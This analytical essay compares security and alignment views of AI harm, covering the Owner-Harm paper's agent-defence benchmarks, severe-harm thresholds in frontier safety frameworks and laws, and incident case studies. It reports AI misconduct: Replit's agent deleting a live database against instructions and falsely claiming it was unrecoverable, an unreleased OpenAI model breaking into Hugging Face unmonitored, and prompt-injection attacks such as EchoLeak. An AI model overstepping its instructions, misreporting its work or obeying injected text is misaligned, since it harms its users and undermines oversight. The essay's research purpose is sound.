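The goals and red lines in the 2025 Model Spec, and the names of the five values in the new one, refer to people or humanity. None of them mentions animals, future people or AI systems as possible victims. Some of the wording could include these groups, but only if a model's trainers chose to read it that way. OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", which could naturally include people who haven't been born yet, and care for "those affected" could include animals.

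Suppose a farmer asks a model for the cheapest way to ventilate a barn, and the cheapest way would leave 5,000 hens dangerously hot in July. If harm to the hens doesn't count in itself, the model should mention the heat only because dead hens would cost the farmer money or because the law protects them. The harm to the hens then counts only derivatively, as the harm to the claimants did.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the OECD's incident form both include harm to the environment. That might cover a poisoned river, but counting environmental harm is different from counting an individual animal's suffering. Gabriel and colleagues include the AI system as one of their four parties, but mainly as one that might gain unfairly at people's expense.

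The fair process that Gabriel and Keeling propose would be hard to apply here, because hens and people born in 2150 can't take part in it. Someone would have to speak for them, and the result would depend heavily on who spoke.

### The deployer as the victim

Alignment researchers often test whether an agent will help a malicious user hurt other people. Such a test can miss an agent that hurts the company running it. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) argues that this gap is serious. Its main examples are weaknesses in Slack's and Microsoft's AI assistants that let attackers extract data, and an AI agent at Meta that posted on an internal forum without permission and exposed operational data for two hours.

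Their term "owner" means whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and is accountable for what it does. Let s₀ be the state of the world before the agent acts, s′ the state afterwards, and U how good each state is for the owner. The agent has caused owner-harm if

U(s′) < U(s₀)

and at least one of its actions helped cause the change. Zhang and Jiang call the harm direct if the agent is its immediate cause and indirect if an attacker manipulated the agent into causing it.

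Whether an action counts as owner-harm depends on what goes into U. Suppose a shop's agent correctly refunds a customer $40 for a broken kettle. The refund is owner-harm if the shop cares only about its bank balance, but it may not be if the shop also cares about keeping its promises. An agent that warned the victims of a con artist who owned it would also harm its owner, and most people would want it to warn them. The definition describes the owner's losses well, but it doesn't cover whether the owner was entitled to avoid them.

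Zhang and Jiang divide owner-harm into eight categories and compare how well four existing frameworks cover them. The frameworks are AgentHarm, ToolEmu, AgentDojo and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications as it stood before its August 2026 edition. AgentHarm tests whether agents help with crimes such as fraud and harassment. ToolEmu tests agents with simulated tools, and AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions in the material an agent reads can divert it from its task.

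| Category | Example | AgentHarm | ToolEmu | OWASP | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | The agent reveals a password | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |
| Infrastructure exposure | It opens a private database to outsiders | None | Partial | Full | None |
| Privacy exposure | It sends personal or confidential data to the wrong person | Partial | Full | Full | Full |
| Inner circle leak | It reveals a client list or merger talks | None | None | None | None |
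| Asset destruction | It deletes files the company needs | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Exfiltration via tools | It smuggles data out through tools it has permission to use | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Hijacking | An attacker gains lasting control of it | None | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Unauthorized autonomy | It makes an important commitment without asking | Partial | Full | Partial | None |

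AgentHarm doesn't fully cover any of the eight problems, which fits its purpose of measuring harm to third parties. OWASP's list fully covers four and partly covers three more, so a security team that used it would already be looking for most of them. The "None" given to OWASP for inner circle leaks seems too low, because the list's entry on sensitive information disclosure includes company data.

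Zhang and Jiang say that none of the existing frameworks formally models the deployer as the victim. That criticism is reasonable for agent safety tests, but FAIR has long measured risk from the point of view of whoever owns the asset. Security assessments ordinarily start from the owner's point of view, which the alignment tests lacked.

The categories also don't cleanly separate the owner's harm from other people's. If a hospital's agent sends out a patient's records, the hospital may be fined and the patient loses her privacy. Zhang and Jiang use the Air Canada chatbot as an example of unauthorized autonomy and treat the airline as the harmed party, although the passenger overpaid.

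### One defence on two benchmarks

To measure the gap, Zhang and Jiang tested a defence called Nous, which checks an agent's actions and blocks the ones that look harmful. It first applies 46 fixed rules. A language model then judges the non-trivial actions that the rules don't settle, and a final layer audits files and sequences of actions for signs of an attack.

On AgentHarm, Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios and wrongly blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, it caught 4 of 27 attacks. AgentDojo's attacks take place in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging settings, and many try to make an agent send money or private information to an attacker. Nous caught one of the ten attacks that Zhang and Jiang class as financial harm.

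You could conclude from this that harm to owners is much harder to spot than harm to strangers. To check, Zhang and Jiang gave the same benchmarks to a general-purpose language model with a simple yes-or-no question and no special training. The results were very different:

| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Nous | 100% | 14.8% (4 of 27) |
| General language model | 62.7% | 59.3% (16 of 27) |

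The language model did about equally well on both. Zhang and Jiang therefore attribute the gap to Nous's fixed rules, which they derived from patterns in AgentHarm. Those rules flag things like dangerous system commands, while an AgentDojo attack might use an ordinary banking tool to make a payment. On their own, the rules caught 1 of the 27 attacks.

This explanation is convincing for the rules, but the evidence that the two kinds of harm are equally easy to detect is weaker. The language model was asked whether an action might be harmful "to the user". In AgentHarm, the user is the person asking for help with a crime, and the victim is someone else. A model that took the question literally would answer no to some very harmful requests, so 62.7% may be too low. On AgentDojo, the language model was given a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's action, which probably made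 detection easier. It wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless AgentHarm scenarios, but Zhang and Jiang give no such figure for AgentDojo, where a classifier that answered yes to everything would also catch all 27 attacks.

The AgentDojo sample is also small, with only 27 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for Nous's score runs from 5.9% to 32.5%. Even the upper end is far below 100%, so the gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

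It is also unclear how far AgentDojo measures harm to deployers. In several of the travel attacks, the agent sends someone's passport or bank details to a stranger. That person is the owner if she runs the assistant herself, but if she is using a travel company's assistant, she is a customer, and much of the harm falls on her rather than the company. Zhang and Jiang count both situations as owner-harm.

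More generally, they argue that you often can't recognize harm to an owner from the action alone. An agent that emails a payroll file to an outside address may be leaking it to a thief or sending it to the company's accountant. To tell the difference, a defence needs information about which resources belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with them, and what the agent may do without asking. When Zhang and Jiang removed the surrounding context from the language model's prompt, its scores fell to 30.0% on AgentHarm and 8.3% on AgentDojo, but they tested only 15 AgentHarm scenarios and 12 AgentDojo attacks. Giving Nous the user's goal didn't help in the plain form they tried, though that test also used only 12 attacks.

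Harm to outsiders can depend on context in the same way. Giving a woman's address to a courier who has her parcel is fine, but giving it to her violent ex-husband is terrible. AgentHarm's scenarios may be easier to recognize as harmful from their content because requests for things like malware are suspicious whoever makes them.

Zhang and Jiang also built a benchmark of 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios covering the eight categories. Nous caught 75.3% of the harmful ones without its final auditing layer and 85.3% with it. The improvement came entirely from hijacking, where detection rose from 43.3% to 93.3%. Zhang and Jiang warn against treating this as independent evidence, since the first author wrote the scenarios after tuning Nous and was the only person to label them. The result shows that the final layer helps on cases like these, but not how Nous would do on cases written by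 someone else.

AgentHarm's harmful scenarios require a user with bad intentions, and AgentDojo's attacks require an outsider to plant instructions. A company could learn a good deal about both threats by running these tests, but it wouldn't learn how often its bot gives a wrong answer to an honest question. Neither score would reflect the harm to the claimant who asks about her benefits and loses $4,000.

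## Severe-harm thresholds in frontier frameworks and laws

Frontier safety frameworks deliberately leave out the claimant's $4,000. They cover harms so large that society as a whole is the victim, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Some of these frameworks and several recent laws set a severe-harm threshold, a number of deaths, injuries or dollars above which they cover a harm.

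These frameworks count a harm above the threshold, such as a pandemic, even if nobody could ever sue the developer over it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims for the benefits of the company's models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". A harm below the threshold counts only if another policy or law covers it.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

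In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first defines severe harm, then works out how a model might contribute to it and sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make the harm noticeably more likely. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI tests new models for this ability and won't release one that has it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

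A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development, and says it will halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

OpenAI therefore uses the severe-harm threshold to choose which dangers to look for and the capability threshold to determine when it has to act. To be listed, a danger must meet the severe-harm threshold and also be plausible, measurable and impossible to bring about in the same way without advanced AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

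### The current definitions

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This is still the published definition, but it may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI no longer thinks the document containing the definition fits the systems it is building.

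Anthropic's policy doesn't put a number on "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons comes closest to a figure, because it concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic still listed this July 2026 version of the policy as current in December.

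Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe risks. This makes the cut-off less abrupt, although the lower levels don't yet cover cyberattacks or manipulation.

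California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses much lower figures than OpenAI's framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people, but amended it in 2026 to match California's definition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in both states and in the EU, which helps explain the similarities.

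OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. It repeats California's figures but mentions only fatalities, not serious injuries.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. A risk is systemic if it comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU's market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

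| Definition | People | Money | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure | No figure | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act | No figure | No figure | No |

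OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. An attack that killed 300 people and did $5 billion of damage would far exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Deaths and damage also count separately, so a disaster that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not meet California's threshold.

### One death a week

Suppose thousands of pharmacies use an AI system to check whether a new prescription is safe with a patient's other drugs. About once a week, somewhere in the country, it misses a dangerous combination and the patient dies. The deaths involve different drugs and unrelated pharmacies.

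The system contributes to 52 deaths a year, but California's threshold of more than 50 victims applies to each incident separately, and each incident has one victim. The system could run for 20 years and contribute to more than 1,000 deaths without meeting the threshold. A lawyer might argue that the faulty software is itself the single incident, but that would be difficult if the deaths didn't stem from a common flaw.

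Even a single large accident might not qualify, because California's definition also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. If a bad update to the pharmacy system killed 60 people in one afternoon, the death toll would be high enough, but an unintentional error about drug interactions wouldn't meet any of these conditions.

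OpenAI's definition has no single-incident condition, so in principle the deaths could add up, though at 52 a year they would take more than 38 years to reach 2,000. The pharmacy system probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's other criteria. The harm isn't new, since pharmacists missed dangerous combinations long before AI. The pharmacies could also stop most of the deaths by switching the system off, so the harm as a whole is neither immediate nor beyond remedy. OpenAI's strictest commitments therefore don't apply, though the company says its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold, and its Model Spec treats a wrong dose as an error the model should avoid.

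The EU handles the pharmacy deaths differently because it has a separate definition for incidents. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
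- serious harm to property or the environment

If the pharmacy system ran on one of the most capable models, each of the 52 deaths could be a serious incident that the model's developer had to report, provided someone noticed the system's part in it. Under the code of practice, a developer has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights. An Irish benefits system that wrongly rejected applicants from one ethnic group more often than others could commit a reportable breach, because EU law forbids racial discrimination in social security. A single claimant's loss of $4,000 from an ordinary wrong answer probably wouldn't be reportable.

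The EU's low threshold applies only to reporting. A developer's duty to assess and reduce risks in advance still concerns systemic risk, so it may report every pharmacy death to the EU while focusing its prevention work on pandemics. California has a milder version of this arrangement. Its developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person, but this rule would not cover the pharmacy deaths because the system stayed under control.

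Thresholds based on deaths and dollars also fit some large harms badly. If a model helped a government mislead millions of voters, there might be no deaths or property damage. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had moved such risks out of its Preparedness Framework and would handle them through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and monitoring for violations. Harmful manipulation reappeared in the company's 2026 document for regulators because the EU's code requires that document to cover four risks, including manipulation. The EU's rules didn't produce a good way to measure it, however. OpenAI calls its approach in the document exploratory, and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

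### Reasons for a threshold

The simplest reason for a high threshold is that attention is limited. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and Google DeepMind (2025) likewise wants to address risks in proportion to their severity. A team that had to investigate every wrong answer about benefits would have little time left to work on pandemic risks.

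That is a good argument for ranking risks, but a single-incident threshold of more than 50 deaths is cruder, because it counts 51 deaths as a catastrophe, disregards 50, and ignores how likely each harm is. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping terrorists kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, far fewer than the pharmacy system's 52. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 100. The two systems' expected tolls are equal at about 1 in 190, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that.

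A company can have one team for catastrophes and another for everyday harms. Anthropic does this, leaving other harms to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This seems sensible as long as the second team has enough staff and authority, but the frameworks contain no test of whether it does.

A second reason is that ordinary law already covers smaller harms. The family of a patient who died could sue the pharmacy or the software company. But liability law often makes the organization that caused a harm pay for only a small part of it, and 52 scattered deaths are hard for it to handle. Each family sees one death, and each doctor may attribute it to the patient's illness. The pattern appears only when someone collects the cases, and a law that covers only large incidents doesn't require anyone to do that.

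The third reason is that nobody can compensate people for an extreme harm. A company that did $200 billion of damage would probably go bankrupt long before it paid in full, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful, as in Shavell's example of the nuclear plant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that aviation and similar industries learned from their accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible or global and leave no chance to learn.

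The argument's strength is that a society might not recover from one sufficiently bad pandemic, while pharmacies can learn from the tenth death and prevent the eleventh. It can't rest on death being irreversible, since money doesn't compensate a dead pharmacy patient either. The difference in recovery justifies strict rules for harms that threaten a society's ability to recover. It is weaker support for a threshold of 50 people, since most countries recover from accidents of that size, however terrible they are for the victims. Legislators may reasonably have chosen a low figure to catch warning signs early, but then 52 separate deaths from one system look like a warning sign too.

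### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Frontier frameworks address harm to society, but the developer usually decides how much risk society should bear. Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) that this makes the frameworks closer to security than to safety. The paper uses an international standard's definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by society's current values. Security, in computing, means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner.

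In this account, safety is also a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, while security often means protecting the boundary around one component. Safety work can stop, at least for a while, once the remaining risk is low enough for society to accept, but security work never finishes because attackers keep adapting. Singhal compares a gun in a safe that only its owner can open, which is secure, with a society in which people don't shoot each other, which is safe. That safety depends on laws, training and norms as well as locks.

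The "conscience" in the title is the judgement that developers train into a model. The fallacy is to think a system is safe because its model has this judgement. For instance, the pharmacy system's model might reliably refuse to help a poisoner but have no way to detect that the pharmacists have stopped double-checking its answers.

Who judges the harms is a separate question from who gets hurt, and from whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Under OWASP's method, the system's owner judges the losses, which are mostly its own. Under a frontier framework, the losses counted are society's, but the owner, in this case the developer, still decides how to weigh them.

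Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the newer version, still finds that the framework depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

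Developers can also judge badly. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on an unreleased model when the model broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Letting companies judge for themselves is riskier when they compete. Google DeepMind may accept more risk from a model if rival models are already as capable and have few safeguards, since releasing another one would add little danger. This is reasonable for one company, but Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if every company reasons this way.

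But a policy can restrain the company that wrote it. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. Singhal accepts that safeguards on a model are necessary and makes no claim about how well they work, but argues that they don't establish safety by themselves.

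Singhal's standard is also hard to apply because nobody has written down how much AI risk society tolerates. California's legislators chose how severe a harm must be, but a risk tolerance must also include a probability, such as at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing more than 50 people. None of the laws compared here sets such a probability. The EU's law is binding, but its code leaves developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

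### What audits and incident reports change

Outside checks are the best reply to Singhal because they take some of the judging away from the developer. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Some companies have begun earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic plans outside reviews of its risk reports.

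An audit against a developer's own framework can show that the developer kept its promises, but not that those promises were strict enough. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an expert will need at least ten hours to get past a model's safeguards against weapons questions. If an outside auditor gets past them in two, the developer has broken its own rule. In California that could bring a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. But if the developer had promised only one hour, the auditor would have had to pass the same model.

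Incident reports can help test developers' promises that their safeguards are sufficient. California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require them within 72 hours when the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If reports showed that models kept getting past safeguards that developers had called sufficient, legislators would have good reason to set the standard themselves.

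This works only for incidents that reach the authorities. Developers first judge which incidents to report. OpenAI, for example, investigates each incident and then decides whether the law requires a report. The pharmacy deaths wouldn't meet California's definition, so regulators there might never see them, while the EU could receive 52 reports a year. To decide which risks it will tolerate, the public needs to know about small harms as well as catastrophes.

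Singhal would also have the reports record who made the relevant decisions, as well as what the model did. For the pharmacy system, they would record who chose the model, who tested it on drug interactions, and who decided that pharmacists no longer needed to check its answers. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to prove that its model hadn't caused a reported harm. This would help the patients' families, who can't inspect the model, but a developer could also be held liable for deaths it didn't cause because it couldn't prove its innocence.

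## The same incidents judged by both harm models

When an incident hurts both the deployer and outsiders, a security team and an alignment team will usually both call it a failure. They are more likely to disagree when the system did what its owner wanted. The table below applies both kinds of framework to six incidents. The security column relies mainly on the scoring methods of OWASP, CVSS and FAIR, and the alignment column mainly on OpenAI's Model Spec, which binds only OpenAI's models but can be used to judge others. The two sides agree if both would treat the incident as a failure that someone needs to fix.

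| Incident | Who was harmed | Security view | Alignment view | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Nobody known, though customers and the people in their files were at risk | Serious loss of confidentiality | The assistant followed text that had no authority and could expose private data | Yes |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, 2025 | The customer using the agent | Loss of integrity and availability | The agent broke an explicit instruction and gave false information | Yes, but they weigh it differently |
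| *Raine v. OpenAI*, about a death in 2025 | A user and his family, according to the lawsuit | Nothing to score | Serious harm to a user, if the allegations are true | No |
| Sexualized images made with Grok, early 2026 | Women and children in the pictures | Little to score unless someone got past a safeguard | Serious harm to third parties | Mostly no |
| Extortion with the help of Claude, 2025 | At least 17 organizations and the people in their records | A serious breach for the victims, a small loss for Anthropic | The model helped a criminal harm third parties | Yes for the victims' security teams |
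| Michigan's false fraud accusations, 2013–2015 | Honest claimants | No failure, because the agency authorized the accusations | Depends on whose aims the system should serve | Only if alignment means obeying the owner |

### Leaked files and a deleted database

EchoLeak was a flaw in the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It let an attacker use prompt injection to extract confidential material without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had exploited it, so as far as anyone knows, it was a near miss.

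Security databases give different severity scores for the vulnerability CVE-2025-32711. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives a CVSS score of 9.3, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classes as critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives 7.5, which is classed as high. Both scores use CVSS version 3.1 and rate the loss of confidentiality as high. The 9.3 score is higher because it is also based on the assumptions that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and that the attacker can alter some data. The first assumption alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. As usual with CVSS, neither score depends on whose messages leak.

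CISA also assessed the flaw with SSVC, the decision tree that includes public well-being as a factor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces CISA's ratings for exploitation, automation and technical impact, but has none for public well-being. That rating depends on what each organization uses the assistant for, so each has to assess it itself.

The Model Spec leads to the same verdict as CVSS, because an outsider's message has no authority over the model and private information shouldn't leak. The same leak would harm both the company and the people in its files, and the same fix protects them all, so the two frameworks easily agree here.

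The Replit incident mainly hurt the customer. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs events for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported his claim that the agent deleted a database after he had told it not to change any code without permission. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) adds that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he called it "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund.

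The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, as the blogger Vanlightly recounts.

This recovery makes a large difference under a method that scores losses. A company that permanently loses its customer records might go out of business, while one that restores them the same day loses some working time. But the agent's behaviour was equally bad whether or not the records could be recovered. It had ignored a clear instruction, and its false report could have made the loss permanent. An alignment team would therefore still want to investigate after the security team had closed the ticket. OWASP's list, which includes excessive agency, would at least prompt the security team to ask why the agent had permission to delete a live database.

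### A death after months of conversation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts, urged him to hide them from his family and gave him practical help.

OpenAI denies that it caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), without ruling on who was at fault. That August the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge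 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Even if every allegation is true, a security team would find little to score. Nobody stole or altered Adam's data, and the service kept running. His parents list ChatGPT's round-the-clock availability and its memory of personal details among the features they say made him dependent on it. The availability that security teams try to protect may therefore have contributed to the harm. The OECD post that separates security incidents from other AI incidents classifies a similar allegation, about a Character.ai chatbot and a teenager, as non-security.

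The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the conversations the parents describe would break OpenAI's own rules.

But the parents also blame the Model Spec itself. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. Under the first Model Spec, the model was supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The parents argue that the model couldn't continue a conversation about suicide without sometimes reinforcing the idea.

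There is a reasonable case for the newer rule, since a flat refusal could leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The parents also contrast the "extra care" wording with the outright refusal of requests for copyrighted material, and take the difference as evidence of OpenAI's priorities. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because refusing to answer a suicidal teenager might do far more damage than refusing to reproduce a novel. Still, a company that wants its model to continue such a conversation has to make sure the model behaves well throughout.

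OpenAI's harm model included people like Adam, but its tests may not have checked for a danger that built up over months. A test with single messages couldn't measure it. According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time. When OpenAI later used conversations with several turns, it scored 73.5%. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

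Harm to users may also be getting more expensive for OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the claims that Meta had recently settled with states. If such suits succeed, a method that counts only the company's losses will give more weight to harms like this one. The same method would have given these harms very little weight in 2024, when they could still have influenced the design.

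### Harm to people who never used the system

From late December 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. Many of the people pictured had never used Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations that month. Nobody seriously disputes that Grok produced such images, though an investigation isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

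A security team would classify the request as a jailbreak if xAI's rules for Grok forbade the image and the user got around them. If the rules allowed the image, the team would see no attack, although the woman in the picture suffered the same harm. Under FAIR, that harm would count only through the reactions it provoked, such as fines and the two national bans.

Alignment documents give the woman in the photograph a stronger position. The February 2025 Model Spec, as Raine and Raine quote it, prohibits sexual content involving minors in every context. Erotica involving adults is acceptable in some contexts, so the objection to digitally undressing a real woman in a photograph rests on harm to her and invasion of her privacy.

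X's response illustrates the difference. It first limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, and days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Limiting a feature to identifiable customers is a normal security measure that makes abusers easier to trace. But it does nothing for the victim of an abuser who pays, whereas the later measure removed the harmful use itself.

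In the extortion case, the user was plainly a criminal. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The account is Anthropic's own, but the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its product.

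The security teams at those 17 organizations could easily score the breaches. Anthropic's direct loss, however, was probably small, because the criminal used an account much as any customer would and didn't need to break into the company. An alignment team would object that the model helped harm third parties, regardless of Anthropic's own loss.

The attacks still fell far below a severe-harm threshold. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic banned the accounts under its ordinary usage rules, and the staff who caught the criminal were doing security work. Security teams can therefore protect outsiders effectively when their employer tells them to look for this kind of harm.

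### When the system does what its owner wants

Michigan's unemployment agency bought an automated fraud-detection system and let it issue accusations. If the 93% error rate applied to all of the roughly 40,000 people accused, about 37,000 were innocent. The settlement averaged just under $2,500 per recipient.

A security assessment of this system would start by listing what could go wrong. A hacker might alter the payment records, an employee might look up a neighbour's claim, or the system might crash on the day that benefits are due. Each of these breaks the agency's rules about who may do what with its system. When the system accuses an honest claimant because two sets of records don't match, it is doing what the agency authorized it to do, so the assessment would not list the accusation.

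This is easier to see in symbols. Let A be everything the owner's policy allows. If a method defines failure as a breach of that policy, its total risk is

the sum of p(e) × L(e) over every event e outside A,

where p(e) is how likely the event is and L(e) is the loss. The false accusations are inside A, so they add nothing to the sum, however large L(e) is.

Direct counting alone can't fix this. In the washing-machine example, the company had listed the flooded kitchens but counted only 5% of the damage, so it could correct the ranking by counting all of it. An agency that measured L(e) by the full harm to claimants would still give the false accusations a score of zero until it added them to its list of events.

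Even then, the agency's accounts could make a false accusation look like a success. Michigan could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, so an honest claimant who had received $1,000 might have to pay $5,000. Suppose she pays, and also spends $3,000 on a lawyer and loan interest. The agency's direct loss, D, is −$5,000 because it gained that much, and the harm to her, H, is $8,000. With a pass-through share of r, the agency counts

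−$5,000 + r × $8,000.

Unless r is above 62.5%, the agency comes out ahead. At 10%, it records a gain of $4,200 from accusing an innocent person.

If the agency's policy had forbidden accusations without human review, each automatic accusation would have been a breach, and an ordinary security method could have counted it. That would be a sensible rule. But the agency writes the policy and had chosen to automate the accusations, while the people with the strongest reason to change the policy had no part in writing it.

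Not all alignment frameworks condemn the system either. Under intent alignment, the verdict depends on what the agency was trying to achieve. If it wanted to catch only real fraud, the system was incompetent. If it wanted to collect as much money as possible and didn't mind who paid, the system did what its principal wanted, and intent alignment gives no more reason to object than the security method does. Gabriel's four-party account does give a reason, because the system unduly favoured its deployer over the people it accused.

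The Model Spec is somewhere in between. If the agency had used an AI agent to write the accusations, OpenAI's hard rules would have forbidden the agent to break the law. But an agent that saw only two mismatched payroll records might not have been able to detect that most such accusations were false. Someone had to collect and check the results to find that out.

In a similar failure, Dutch authorities wrongly identified thousands of families as childcare-benefit fraudsters. Vei, Giudici and colleagues point out in *AI Harmonics* (2025) that the families suffered unequal treatment as well as financial loss. A refund would correct only the financial loss. A data protection impact assessment could have covered both harms in advance.

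### Who is harmed in the incident data

Vei and colleagues also examined who gets hurt in a larger set of cases. They used 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 for AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Each annotation links an incident to a type of harm and a group of victims, and one incident can have several annotations.

Users and vulnerable groups, which include women, children, disabled people and minorities, appear most often. Violations of human rights and civil liberties have 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, while physical harm has 22 and 14. Investors, meaning shareholders in the company that built or deployed the system, hardly appear. The typical victim in this data is therefore someone a security method would treat as an outsider.

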